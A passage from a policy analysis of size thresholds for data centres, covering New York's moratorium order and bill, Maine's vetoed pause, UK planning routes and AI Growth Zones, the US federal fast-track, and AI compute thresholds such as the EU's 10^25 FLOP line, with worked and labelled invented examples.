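The rules that follow the pause could matter more. The Hochul administration suggests that local governments should get $1 million in benefits for each megawatt. If the state demanded this only from 50 MW upwards, and a megawatt earned $2 million as in the earlier example, developers would shrink any plan between 50 and 100 MW to just under 50 MW. The state has not yet set the threshold for those rules.

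### Applications already in the pipeline

Most new rules exempt some projects already under way, because their developers spent money relying on the old rules. The rules differ on how far along a project has to be. The Dutch ban exempts projects with building permits. New York's order exempts permit applications that the environmental department had determined to be complete before 14 July. The bill instead exempts data centres that start construction on or before the day it takes effect, along with renewals and modifications of existing approvals.

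The two tests can give opposite results for the same project. The examples below are invented and assume that the bill takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Project | Under the order | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| 80 MW, application complete in June 2026, no permit or building work by the end of the year | may proceed | paused |
| 80 MW, building work begun in October 2026, a state permit still to come | paused | may proceed |
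| 30 MW, no permit or building work by the end of the year | not covered | paused |
| 30 MW, building work begun in November 2026 | not covered | may proceed |

If both measures were in force, an 80 MW project would have to satisfy both tests.

Under the state's permit rules, an application that needs an environmental review usually isn't complete until the agency in charge has accepted a draft impact statement or decided that the project doesn't need one. So a developer that filed its forms a year earlier may still be subject to the restrictions. Mondaq advises owners to get their status confirmed in writing.

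The order took effect on the day Hochul signed it, so nobody could rush to qualify. The bill has given developers more than six months' notice. Those planning 50 MW or more gain little, because the order already blocks most of them. But a developer planning 30 MW can get its permits now and start digging before the governor decides. The definitions in the bill's section on the pause do not cover "commencing construction", so it is unclear how much work would count. Clearing the land might be enough, or the state might expect foundations.

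Neither pause bans construction. The order leaves local permits alone, so a developer can collect zoning approvals while it waits for the state. It also applies only to data centres that need state environmental permits. A 60 MW site that needed none, perhaps because it used batteries for backup and discharged its water to a town sewer, could go ahead. The bill would close part of this gap by also covering registrations and any "other form of approval", but it would still not affect a project that needed no approval from the department.

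### What the computers are for

The order exempts data centres used primarily for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, including Empire AI, the state's computing project for universities. Hochul's office said that such facilities typically use less electricity, according to WXXI News' *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (2026). If so, most are below 50 MW and the exemption matters only for the larger ones. A 70 MW university computing centre, however, takes as much power from the grid as a 70 MW cloud site.

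The bill's exemption is much narrower. It leaves out facilities that a public research institution owns or controls and uses for research, and it excludes manufacturing from the kinds of computing it counts. It has no general exemption for schools or hospitals, so it would pause a private hospital group's 25 MW data centre, which the order would not cover. The bill's wording does not support DLA Piper's description of the two measures as having the same exemptions.

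A test of purpose is easier to dispute than a test of size. An AI company could call the training of new models research, although the order's examples are academic. A landlord might let 60% of a building to a medical firm and the rest to a cloud company, then claim that the building is primarily for medical care. The state could check leases when it grants the permit, but tenants may change later. A rule meant to protect the grid could avoid the problem by exempting only the megawatts that serve the favoured purpose and applying the threshold to the rest.

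Changing the purpose of an existing site is another uncertain case. Greenidge Generation ran a bitcoin mine with more than 20,000 computers at a power plant on Seneca Lake. The company, now called Vulcan Infrastructure and Power, wants to turn the mine into a data centre and is asking for another 200 MW from the grid. *Upstate NY crypto mine seeks to become data center* (Misdary, 2026) reported that the environmental department would not say whether the order applied, and that the department had received no new application for the change of use.

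The order covers "construction or expansion", and 200 MW of extra power looks like an expansion. If the company only replaced mining machines with AI servers inside the same walls, it could argue that it was doing neither. The site also may not count as a data centre until the new servers arrive, because the order's definition covers sites that provide data storage, cloud computing or content delivery, and a bitcoin mine does not obviously do any of these.

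### The bill's fate

In July Governor Hochul's office called the bill complicated and said it would take time to work through with the legislature, according to CNA's *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026). The order could take effect immediately. Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie said at the time that Hochul was still willing to talk and that the order did not mean she would veto the bill.

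Governor Hochul had taken no action by 23 November, when WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026) reported that she had rejected a different AI bill as "inflexible". Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (2026) reported that Gonzalez spoke at a rally for the moratorium bill on 2 December, when it had not yet reached the governor.

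Hochul could also seek amendments, as Bill Conrad, an Assembly member from Tonawanda who voted for the bill, expects. According to Mondaq, in 2024 she cut New York City's planned congestion toll from $15 to $9 before letting it go ahead. A similar compromise might raise the threshold above 20 MW or widen the exemptions. Hochul has said that, whatever she does with the bill, data centres will have to "bring their own power" or pay a premium for electricity.

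So far, the order has mainly caused delay. Hochul has said that 30 applications were under consideration in the state, and some of those may have been complete before July. The order has also taken some pressure off towns, which had been passing what her office called a "patchwork" of local moratoriums. When one town pauses data centres, a developer can try another. The state pause removes that option for projects of 50 MW or more that need a state permit, but a 40 MW project can still look for a willing town.

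### One project in Maine

Maine nearly had the first statewide pause on data centres. Its bill, LD 307, would have applied to those of 20 MW or more, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on 24 April 2026 because it did not exempt a $550 million project in Jay. AP's *New York won’t build big data centers for a year* (2026) describes Jay as a town that has struggled after a mill closed.

Lawmakers who wanted to keep both the pause and the Jay project could have written the exception in several ways. Naming the project would have been the most exact method and would have shown everyone who benefited, but other towns with a closed factory could then have asked for the same treatment. Exempting applications filed before a certain date would have worked if the Jay developer had filed by then, but it would also have let through anyone else who had. An exception for former industrial sites would have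 had a better justification, since old mills often have a strong grid connection and land that nobody wants for farming. However, it would also have covered every later project on such land. Raising the threshold above the size of the Jay project would have exempted all smaller projects too.

The legislature passed the bill without an exception, and Mills couldn't add one herself, so the whole state went without a pause because of one project. Whether the bill's supporters would have done better to accept an exemption depends on how many other large projects Maine was likely to see. If Jay was the only serious one, a pause that exempted it would have stopped almost nothing at first, though it would have applied to the next developer.

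In New York, the negotiation comes after the vote. Governor Hochul can ask for amendments before she signs a bill, which makes it easier to trade an exemption for her signature. So far the public debate has been about general exemptions, and the governor's support has not depended on exempting any single project.

### Bringing your own power

A data centre with its own power plant can escape rules aimed at grid users. New York's order covers any site that can consume 50 MW, wherever the power comes from. The state's bill covers only sites that receive electric, gas or water service from a utility or municipality, have asked for it, or have caused one of them to incur costs in providing it. On that wording, the bill would not cover a 500 MW data centre with no such ties.

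Few developers could use this route. A site with gas turbines normally buys its gas, and the bill applies if the seller counts as a gas utility under state law. A single water main would also bring a site under the bill. The wording makes sense for a bill that is largely about protecting other customers from higher charges, since a site with no utility connection can't raise those charges. It makes less sense for the moratorium, because the turbines would pollute the air either way.

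In July 2026 the EPA made private power plants easier to run by issuing guidance that plants mainly serving data centres fall outside the Acid Rain Program. Congress created the programme in 1990 to cut sulphur dioxide from power stations. Plants in it must hold an allowance for each ton they emit, monitor their emissions continuously and report them to the EPA, which publishes the figures.

The Clean Air Act applies the programme to a "utility unit", meaning one that serves a generator that "produces electricity for sale". A company that burns gas in its own turbines and uses all the power itself sells no electricity, so it has a strong case that the programme does not cover its plant. The case is weaker if a separate energy company owns the plant and sells all its output to the data centre next door, since that is a sale in the ordinary sense of the word.

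Supporters of a wide exemption can point to the definition's rule for cogeneration plants, which make useful heat as well as electricity. A new cogeneration plant counts as a utility unit only if it supplies more than a third of its potential output, and more than 25 MW, to a utility's distribution system for sale. This suggests that Congress had in mind plants that feed the public grid. Opponents can reply that Congress wrote this exception only for cogeneration. An ordinary plant that sends 80% of its power to a data centre and sells the other 20% to the grid is producing electricity for sale, and the general definition makes no exception for plants that mainly do something else.

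The opponents seem to have the stronger argument about plants that sell to the grid or belong to a separate seller, and the guidance does not settle the question. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, American courts no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute. A later administration could also withdraw the guidance, and a plant built without the monitoring equipment might then have to install it.

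The allowances themselves would cost a gas plant very little. A 100 MW plant running all year produces 876,000 megawatt-hours. At about 9 million British thermal units (Btu) of gas per megawatt-hour, and the EPA's standard figure of 0.0006 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million Btu, it emits

876,000 × 9 × 0.0006 ≈ 4,700 pounds, or about 2.4 tons.

The same plant might emit around 40 tons of nitrogen oxides with good controls and ten times as much with basic ones. The programme doesn't cap nitrogen oxides from gas plants, but it requires operators to measure and report them. Neighbours of an exempt plant would therefore lose a public record of its emissions. Other air-pollution rules still apply, including the major-source reviews that depend on tons emitted per year.

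Under an existing size threshold, a new unit can be exempt from the programme if the generators it serves total 25 MW or less and it burns low-sulphur fuel such as pipeline gas. Eight 20 MW turbines, each with its own generator, could therefore stay outside the programme, while two 80 MW turbines would be covered. The guidance matters most for developers who want larger, usually more efficient turbines.

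### Moved, stopped or waiting

When one place restricts data centres, developers may build in another. Samuels warned that New York's pause would encourage companies to "move their investments elsewhere", and Getlen argued that states with looser rules gain an advantage whenever another state halts development. Sites that train AI models are the most likely to move because they can run almost anywhere with enough power, while data centres that serve customers in New York City have fewer possible locations.

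A project that disappears from New York after July 2026 has not necessarily moved to another state. The developer may have cut it to 49 MW, be waiting for the study to finish, or have run out of money. Developers also often request power for the same project from grid companies in several states and build wherever they get it first, so one that withdraws from New York and builds in Ohio might have chosen Ohio anyway.

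There would be good evidence that the order had moved a project if a developer already had a site, a customer and an application in New York before the order, then withdrew and built a data centre of similar size for the same customer in another state. A statement to investors giving the order as the reason would strengthen that evidence. No such case had been documented by early December 2026.

TeraWulf's expansion in Kentucky is not clear evidence of a company moving to avoid New York's order. The company runs a large campus in New York called Lake Mariner, and the order threw its Lansing plans into doubt. TeraWulf has since doubled the power contracted for its Muskie campus in eastern Kentucky, from 500 to 1,000 MW. But it bought the Muskie site in May, when Hochul was still ruling out a moratorium. It attributes the expansion to customer interest and available power, and it still lists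 New York among the states where it is developing new campuses. Kentucky's governor has also issued an order on data centres, so the company has not escaped regulation by building there.

For a whole state, a researcher could compare applications before and after the pause in three groups of places. The figures here are invented.

| | Applications in the year before | In the year after | Expected after, with 20% growth |
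|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 20 | 5 | 24 |
| Neighbouring states | 40 | 60 | 48 |
| Distant states | 100 | 120 | 120 |

Growth in the distant states shows how many applications to expect without the pause. New York has 19 fewer than expected and its neighbours have 12 more, so about 12 of the 19 projects seem to have moved, while the other seven are stopped or waiting. The method fails if projects also move to the distant states, because growth there would then include the effect of the pause.

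Projects moving from New York to Texas would be hard to detect in state totals. In July, Cleanview counted 9,797 MW of planned capacity in New York and 98,633 MW in Texas. If all of New York's planned capacity moved to Texas, the Texan total would rise by only about 10%, in a market that is already growing fast. New York has also not been a destination for the largest hyperscale sites so far, as AP noted, and many of the planned ones might never have opened under the old rules. Researchers would learn more by following named projects than by comparing totals.

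Relocation is easier to see where the alternative is close by. South Korea's grid assessment seems to have sent large projects from the Seoul area to other regions, although many have yet to be built. In the best-known international case, Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and began to allow a limited number again in 2022. Over the same period, developers turned to Johor, the Malaysian state just across the strait. Johor had hardly any data-centre capacity in 2021 but more than 1,000 MW by 2024, including capacity under construction and planned.

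Many of Johor's customers wanted to be near Singapore's businesses and undersea cables, so the pause probably moved some of them there. But it can't account for all the growth, because land and power are cheaper in Johor, and the AI boom brought in companies that might have chosen it even without the pause.

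## Thresholds that qualify large projects for government help

Most size thresholds impose duties on larger projects. In New South Wales, for example, proposed grid charges would start at 15 MW, according to Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *NSW data centre guidelines and network connection consultation paper*. Some thresholds instead qualify large projects for government help, so developers gain from being larger, or from appearing larger on paper. The United Kingdom has several such schemes, which measure size in different ways.

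### When it pays to grow

The model of developers who shrink their plans to stay below a threshold also works in reverse. Suppose the government's help is worth H to a developer, and each megawatt beyond the planned size loses c, because no tenant wants it. A developer planning n megawatts, where n is below the threshold T, gains by growing to T when

c(T − n) < H, which is the same as n > T − H/c.

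Suppose a project qualifies for £30 million of help at 100 MW, and a developer loses £2 million on each megawatt it adds to its plan (all figures are invented). The help would then cover the loss on up to 15 extra megawatts, so developers would enlarge any plan between 85 and 100 MW to reach the threshold. A researcher would look for a gap in project sizes below the threshold and a cluster just above it.

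Appearing larger can cost much less than building larger. If officials look only at the size on the application, and each extra megawatt on paper costs £0.3 million in fees and design work, H/c is 100 MW and almost any project is worth inflating. Governments therefore have to check that developers who receive help build as much as they promised, and that developers who avoid duties don't build more than they declared.

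### Opting in to the national route

Until January 2026, developers in England had to apply to the local council for even the largest data centres. Since then they have been able to ask to use the planning route for nationally significant infrastructure, such as large power stations. If ministers agree that the project is nationally significant, they issue a direction under section 35 of the Planning Act 2008. The developer then applies for a development consent order, a single approval that can also cover access roads and compulsory purchase of land. The Planning Inspectorate examines the application, and ministers decide.

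Developers can still choose to apply to the council. The industry body techUK had asked for that choice and welcomed the government's decision to allow it in *Government Statement published on Recognising Data Centres as Nationally Significant Infrastructure* (2025).

The regulations set no minimum size. According to Mondaq's *Data Centres And The NSIP Regime*, the government pointed to a 2013 policy statement on business projects, which lists substantial size, floorspace and a contribution to economic growth as signs of national significance. WilmerHale's *Data Centers In The UK* (2026) describes the decision as case by case, with no "hard-edged rules".

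The first developer to get a direction relied heavily on the project's size. Slough Holdings UK Limited wants to build up to three data centres of about 100 MW each on a landfill site at Wapseys Wood in Buckinghamshire. In its request, *Section 35 Direction* (2026), the company argued that the campus would be among the ten largest in the country and meet about 5% of national need over five years. It also said the maximum building footprint would be six times an indicative threshold in the 2013 statement.

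The site would have its own gas-fired power station of 270 to 350 MW. Gas plants above 50 MW in England must use the national route, so the company would have needed ministers' consent for the power station even if the council had decided on the data centres. The company argued that a single application would be simpler and that the link between the power station and the data centres strengthened its case. The developer of a smaller data centre with a 60 MW gas plant could make the same argument, so developers may be able to qualify by adding generation instead of computing.

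Ministers agreed in March 2026 to give a Buckinghamshire landfill data centre nationally significant status, according to Computer Weekly's *Bucks landfill datacentre first to get Nationally Significant status*. That settled who would decide on the project, but the company still needs consent to build. On 2 December ministers issued another direction, for a campus near King's Lynn in Norfolk, according to the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Data Centre Campus, Longmarsh Green Energy, Norfolk* (2026).

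The national route may offer developers predictability more than speed. Brown's *Planning Data Centres In The UK* (2026) gives about six months for the examination and another three for the decision, but the developer must first consult the public and prepare a much larger application. WilmerHale puts the whole process at about 18 months, which the government wants to cut to 12. The engineering firm Hoare Lea found that data centres took about 18 months on average to get planning consent, according to Osborne Clarke's *Planning, AI and cyber rule changes bring new risks* (2026). These figures cover different kinds of project, but they don't suggest that the national route is much quicker for a developer with a cooperative council.

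### The proposed 100 MW line

On 28 October 2026, the government published a draft National Policy Statement, which would guide ministers' decisions and proposes a threshold of 100 MW of rated IT load. According to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026), the policy will apply to projects whose developers request a direction, so a 200 MW project could still go to its council. HeadTopics' *Reino Unido impulsa centros de datos estratégicos para IA con condiciones estrictas* (2026) describes the threshold as indicative and still under consultation. That fits the official description better than EconoTimes' *Commons Panel Examines Planning Rules for Large UK Data Centers* (2026), which reported that projects of that size "would enter" the national process, making it sound automatic.

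The consultation, which closes on 8 January 2027, invites views on whether 100 MW is the right figure. A committee of MPs is also examining the draft. In its call for evidence, UK Parliament's *National Policy Statement for Data Centres Committee launches call for evidence* (2026), the committee asks whether the threshold captures the projects "most likely to have nationally significant impacts". It also asks whether the draft deals properly with the combined effects of several data centres in one area. Three separate 90 MW projects around the same town would each fall below the threshold, although together they would total 270 MW.

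A threshold of 100 MW of IT load would not be very selective. In Britain's grid queue, 206 data-centre projects have requested more than 100 MW. Fewer than 206 would qualify, because the requests are for grid power, and at a PUE of 1.3 a site with 100 MW of IT load needs a 130 MW connection. Many of the projects will never be built. Even so, forty projects of 100 MW would fill the gap between the country's current data-centre capacity of about 2,000 MW and the 6,000 MW or so that the government thinks it needs by 2030.

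Developers can also adjust a project's rated IT load. If the British policy used the EU's definition, a developer with a 95 MW design could reach 100 MW by keeping less equipment in reserve, without adding any servers.

### 500 MW for an AI Growth Zone

AI Growth Zones are areas where the UK government offers data centres help with planning, grid connections and energy prices. It has designated five, according to WilmerHale. Two are in England (Culham, near Oxford, and Cobalt Park, outside Newcastle), two are in Wales (on and around Anglesey, and on Ford's old factory site at Bridgend) and one is in Scotland (Lanarkshire). The government has promised lower electricity costs in the zones from April 2027 if the legislation is ready.

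To become a zone, a site must show that it will have access to 500 MW by 2030. Osborne Clarke points out that this is circular for many developers, who could get 500 MW in time only with the grid priority and the right to own high-voltage equipment that come with zone status.

Five areas have been chosen, so some places can evidently meet the test. But the test favours places that already have strong grid connections, such as Anglesey, where a nuclear power station closed in 2015. That makes sense if the aim is to get as much capacity as possible by 2030, but it does little for sites where the grid is the only obstacle. According to Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026), Microsoft withdrew in October 2026 from a planned £2 billion data centre at Loughton in Essex, reportedly after the network operator warned that adequate power might not arrive until the early to mid-2030s.

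The government could resolve this circularity with provisional designations. It could ask the grid company when a site would get 500 MW if it had priority, designate the site on that basis, and withdraw the status if the developer missed its deadlines. However, capacity set aside for a site that failed would be unavailable to others in the meantime.

The 500 MW test applies to the zone as a whole, so a 90 MW data centre inside a zone can benefit from the size of its neighbours. Its developer gains more from choosing the right location than from building a bigger project.

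### The Covenant and "strategic" projects

The government's Data Centre Covenant, published on the same day as the draft policy statement, sets five tests covering energy costs, local communities, the environment, jobs and UK suppliers, and national security. The Covenant encourages all data centres to meet them but requires this only of "strategic" projects whose developers want extra help. The House of Commons Library briefing *Data centres* therefore calls it voluntary.

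Under the tests, new facilities should have a PUE of 1.3 or better, and strategic ones should report their energy and water use every year. Strategic developers should also agree a Local Benefit Plan, with spending linked to the project's size, but the government hasn't set the amount. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer suggest that the £5,000 per megawatt a year expected of onshore wind farms may be a guide. At that rate a 100 MW data centre would pay £500,000 a year, a small sum for a project that costs close to a billion pounds.

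In return, the government would reserve future grid capacity for strategic projects and give them capacity released when others leave the queue. It may also arrange for them to take over connection contracts dated before 2030. "Exceptionally strategic" projects could run temporary generators on site while they wait for a grid connection.

The government has not defined "strategic". It plans to select projects through its Connections Accelerator Service, and each would need sponsorship from a government department, a devolved government or a regional mayor. Each would also have to meet criteria in a forthcoming framework document, and size may or may not be one of them.

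While the term stays vague, developers can't pick a size that just qualifies. They can still compete for sponsors, which will probably be easier for large companies with contacts in government. The vagueness also makes land hard to value or lend against, since a site labelled strategic could be worth much more than an identical one without the label.

A project that moves up the grid queue pushes others back, whereas faster planning approval for one data centre needn't delay another. A company whose contract was transferred to a strategic project might lose its connection altogether. According to Legal 500, the government has not explained whether the transfer would need the company's consent or whether the company would be compensated.

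### Scotland's 50 MW notification

Since August 2026, councils in Scotland have had to notify Scottish ministers of any planning application for a new data centre above 50 MW within seven days of validating it. The Scottish Government's *Data centre planning direction* (2026) states that the aim is to monitor the pipeline of applications and its implications for infrastructure.

Notification also lets ministers take over an application and decide it themselves. A developer can't request this under the direction or opt out of it, so there is no advantage in exceeding 50 MW. On the day of the announcement, ministers took over an appeal about an Edinburgh data centre that the council had refused against the advice of its own chief planning officer.

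Scotland's national planning framework treats "green data centres" as national development, so developers don't have to show that building one is acceptable in principle. According to Mondaq, the framework doesn't define "green".

### The American fast-track above 100 MW

In the United States, President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, offers federal help to data centres that need more than 100 MW of new load for training AI models, running them, simulation or generating synthetic data. A data centre must also meet one of four conditions: its sponsor has committed at least $500 million, it adds more than 100 MW of load, it protects national security, or a cabinet secretary designates it. Almost any project that meets the definition will also meet the load condition, so the 100 MW threshold largely determines which data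 centres qualify.

Qualifying projects can seek loans, grants, tax incentives and a place in a federal programme that publishes a permit timetable. The order also directs agencies to look for ways to shorten environmental reviews.

On a literal reading, a campus with 90 MW for AI and 60 MW for ordinary cloud services would not qualify, but a 110 MW site used entirely for AI would. Developers therefore gain by describing as much of their load as possible as AI, which is fairly easy because the same building can hold either kind of server and tenants may change.

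Some of the order's effects don't depend on its threshold. In 2026 the Army Corps of Engineers, which regulates building in wetlands, added data centres to the developments that can use a standard national permit. That permit limits the area of wetland lost, usually to half an acre, and has no power threshold. The Energy Department also offered land for AI data centres at four of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee.

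A project on private land that affects no wetlands or protected species may need few federal permits, so the federal fast-track matters less to it. The fast-track also doesn't override state rules, so a 110 MW AI data centre in New York could qualify for federal help while the state's pause held up its environmental permits.

### From 90 MW to 110 MW

A developer plans a data centre with 90 MW of IT load and considers adding 20 MW. The table assumes that the PUE is 1.3 and that the government and Ofgem adopt their proposals unchanged.

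| | 90 MW of IT load | 110 MW of IT load |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection needed | 117 MW | 143 MW |
| Security for the grid offer | £27.8–83.4 million | £34.0–101.9 million |
| England: who decides | Council, or ministers on appeal | Council, or ministers from the start if they agree |
| England: presumption of consent | Not directly, though the policy may carry weight | Yes, on the national route |
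| England: environmental assessment | Case by case | Case by case |
| Scotland: who decides | Council, unless ministers take over | Council, unless ministers take over |
| Scotland: environmental assessment | Required | Required |

In England the larger project gains access to ministers and to a policy that makes refusal unlikely. It must also provide another £6.2 to £18.5 million in refundable security, but construction is the larger expense. Ofgem assumes a capital cost of £9.5 million per megawatt, so an extra 20 MW would cost at least £190 million. Few developers would spend that just to change the decision-maker, but one with a tenant for most of the extra space might.

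The developer could reach the threshold more cheaply by improving the PUE from 1.3 to 1.17, which would let the original 117 MW connection support 100 MW of IT load. This would be a real efficiency gain if the developer delivered it. A claim of 110 MW of IT load on the same connection would imply a PUE of 1.06, which should make an official suspicious. Officials could therefore catch the crudest exaggerations by comparing the planning application with the grid contract.

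Officials would also need to check what the developer built. Planning consent usually sets a maximum that the developer doesn't have to reach. A developer could apply for three 40 MW buildings, get a national decision on 120 MW, and build only two.

In Scotland, enlarging the project to 110 MW does not change which planning rules apply, because it is above 50 MW at either size. To avoid those rules, the developer would have to cut the project almost in half.

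Greystoke's proposal for a 90 MW data centre on a former landfill near Iver, Buckinghamshire, shows what the ordinary English planning route can involve. Computer Weekly's *UK government ‘blindly accepted’ Iver datacentre environmental assurances, it is claimed* reports that the council refused the first application in September 2022 and a minister dismissed the appeal. The council refused a larger version in June 2024, but a new government took over that appeal and approved the project in July 2025. Six months later, facing a legal challenge, the government admitted a "serious logical error" in deciding that the project needed no environmental assessment, because it had relied on environmental measures that the permission did not secure. The case later ended in a settlement.

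### Choosing the reviewer

Supporters of voluntary entry can argue that it removes the usual loopholes. Developers have no reason to keep a project at 99 MW to avoid an optional route, and splitting a project only makes it harder to qualify. A compulsory threshold would give developers with friendly councils a reason to stay just below it.

Developers who can choose between council and ministerial review will tend to pick whichever is more likely to approve their project. Suppose one council approves 80% of large data centres, another approves 30%, and ministers would approve 60% in either area. If both areas have the same number of projects, councils alone would approve 55% overall and ministers alone 60%. If developers can choose, those in the first area stay with the council and those in the second go to ministers, which raises the approval rate to 70% even if no reviewer lowers its standards.

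Tom Hegarty, a spokesman for the campaign group Foxglove, told Computer Weekly that ministers had given developers a "power to bypass local democracy". Local councillors no longer have the deciding vote, but the developer must still consult residents, and anyone with an interest can make submissions to the examination.

Developers could already get round a hostile council by appealing to ministers, as Greystoke did. The national route lets them go to ministers without first being refused by the council, and the draft policy adds the presumption of consent. Ministers decide which projects can use the route, but this is a weak safeguard because their government wants to triple data-centre capacity.

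The timing strengthened the objection. In February 2026, Foxglove and other groups wrote to the technology secretary asking that the new policy deal properly with energy use and environmental damage (Foxglove, *Data centres National Policy Statement and environmental impact*, 2026). Ministers admitted Wapseys Wood a month later, more than seven months before they published the draft policy. Even as a draft, the policy may influence the final decision on that project, because the government said in a committee debate that ministers could take a published draft into account (Parallel Parliament, *Draft Infrastructure Planning (Business or Commercial Projects) (Amendment) Regulations 2025*, 2025).

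Letting developers opt in to the national route solves the problem of projects sized just below a threshold. But it also gives developers, who have the most to gain from the decision, the first say in who makes it. Scotland avoids this by requiring councils to report every large application and letting ministers choose which ones to take over. England could keep its national route and do the same, so that a council or local residents could also ask ministers to decide a large project. The government is preparing a power to move individual projects out of the national route, but at present only developers can ask to join it.

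## Computing thresholds and how they relate to power

The American fast-track applies to sites with more than 100 MW of AI load, so it uses electricity as a stand-in for computing. Other rules measure computing directly, and most of them deal with the safety of AI models rather than the grid. A site can be far above one kind of threshold and far below the other.

### FLOP, FLOP/s and megawatts

Training an AI model means adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model does well on its training data. The number of arithmetic operations this takes is measured in FLOP. The speed of a cluster, a group of chips wired together to work on one job, is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats FLOP as a proxy for a model's potential capabilities, and speed as a sign of whether a cluster could do large-scale training.

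FLOP measure an amount of computation and FLOP/s measure its rate, just as megawatt-hours measure energy and megawatts measure power. A small cluster can therefore reach any FLOP total if it runs for long enough. The units are easy to confuse because writers often shorten both to "FLOPs", and the German trade article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* notes that even official documents mix them up.

| | Training computation | Cluster speed | Site power |
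|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | FLOP | FLOP/s | MW |
| What it indicates | How capable a model may be | Who could train a large model, and how quickly | The burden on the grid and the surroundings |
| Who knows it first | The developer | The owner of the chips | The grid company |
| When it is final | At the end of training | When the chips are in place | Often years before opening |
| Oversight it suits | Model safety | Knowing who holds large clusters | Grid planning and environmental rules |

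The effects of computing and power use also spread differently. A developer can copy a trained model to any country, so the people it harms may live far from the data centre that produced it. Noise, fumes and grid strain stay close to the site. A 25 MW building full of AI chips could therefore matter a great deal to model safety and little to its neighbours, while a 300 MW data centre that streams films has a large effect on its neighbours and none on model safety.

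### Thresholds on training computation

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can do many tasks, poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Below that threshold, developers mainly have to document their models and respect copyright. Above it, according to *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, they also have to assess risks, test the model for dangerous abilities, secure it against attack and report serious incidents to the European Commission. A lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP helps to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. The Austrian regulator RTR estimates that training Meta's Llama 3 405B, whose weights anyone can download, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

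The threshold creates only a presumption, so it is less rigid than most megawatt thresholds. A developer whose model exceeds it can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it.

These duties are in force. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed its rules on high-risk uses, but kept the original timetable for the largest models' duties (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

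The United States set a higher threshold in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but the threshold is still in use. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10^26 FLOP as a standard trigger for extra scrutiny, and a California law that took effect in January 2026 uses it to define a frontier model.

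The case for these thresholds resembles Ofgem's case for exempting small projects from its fee. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, so a high threshold covers the riskiest work with little burden on everyone else. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accepts thresholds as a compromise between what policymakers care about and what they can measure, but points out that most risks vary continuously.

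Computing thresholds go out of date faster than megawatt ones. Training computation for the leading models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). At that rate, a threshold set at the level of the largest model would be a sixteenth of the largest model's level two years later and would cover many ordinary models, which is a reason to raise it. But better algorithms reduce the FLOP needed for a given ability, so a model just below the threshold may soon match one that was above it, which is a reason to lower it. Which reason matters more depends on whether the rule is meant to cover the most advanced models of the day or any model with a certain level of ability. In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold without going back to the full Parliament.

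### Thresholds on clusters and chip exports

The 2023 order also required owners to report the location and total computing power of large clusters, whether or not they had trained anything on them. A cluster qualified if its machines were in a single data centre, were connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could together theoretically reach 10^20 operations per second. This requirement ended with the rest of the order in January 2025.

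The network condition separated AI clusters from ordinary cloud sites, where thousands of servers do unrelated jobs and don't need such fast links. The single-site condition is the weak point, because chips in two different towns would count as two clusters.

Export rules control who gets the chips. American rules are mostly based on the performance of each chip, but some have also limited quantity. They measure chips by total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, scores about 15,800 points. In January 2025 the Commerce Department published the AI diffusion rule, which gave most countries an allowance of 790 million points each up to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A buyer could also order chips totalling up to 26.9 million points a year, about 1,700 H100s, without an individual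 licence. In May 2025 the department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it.

In January 2026 the department agreed to consider licences for selling chips like Nvidia's H200 to China, on condition that the total computing power shipped there stayed within half of what American customers received of the same product. This limit grows with American sales. It is also harder to get round by splitting orders, because it counts all shipments of a product to China, whereas the earlier allowance of 1,700 H100s applied to each buyer, which gave large customers a reason to order through several companies.

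### How long 10^26 FLOP takes

Converting megawatts into FLOP requires the power usage effectiveness (PUE), the power and speed of each chip, and the utilisation, which is the share of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice. Utilisation is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other.

The example below uses Nvidia's Blackwell racks, which hold 72 chips and draw about 130 kW, or 1.8 kW per chip including the rack's CPUs and networking. Each chip can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The table assumes a PUE of 1.25, a utilisation of 40% and a site used only to train one model.

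| Step | 30 MW connection | 100 MW connection |
|---|---|---|
| IT load | 24 MW | 80 MW |
| Chips | 13,300 | 44,400 |
| Top speed | 3.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s | 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP/s |
| Speed at 40% utilisation | 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s | 4.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s |
| Time for 10^25 FLOP | 9 days | 2.6 days |
| Time for 10^26 FLOP | 87 days | 26 days |

Both sites use about 62,500 megawatt-hours to reach 10^26 FLOP, but the larger one gets there sooner. At 30% utilisation, the times rise to 116 days for the smaller site and 35 for the larger. With the older H100 chips at 40% utilisation, they rise to about 155 and 47 days. Few companies would give a whole site to one run, because they also need chips for experiments and for serving users.

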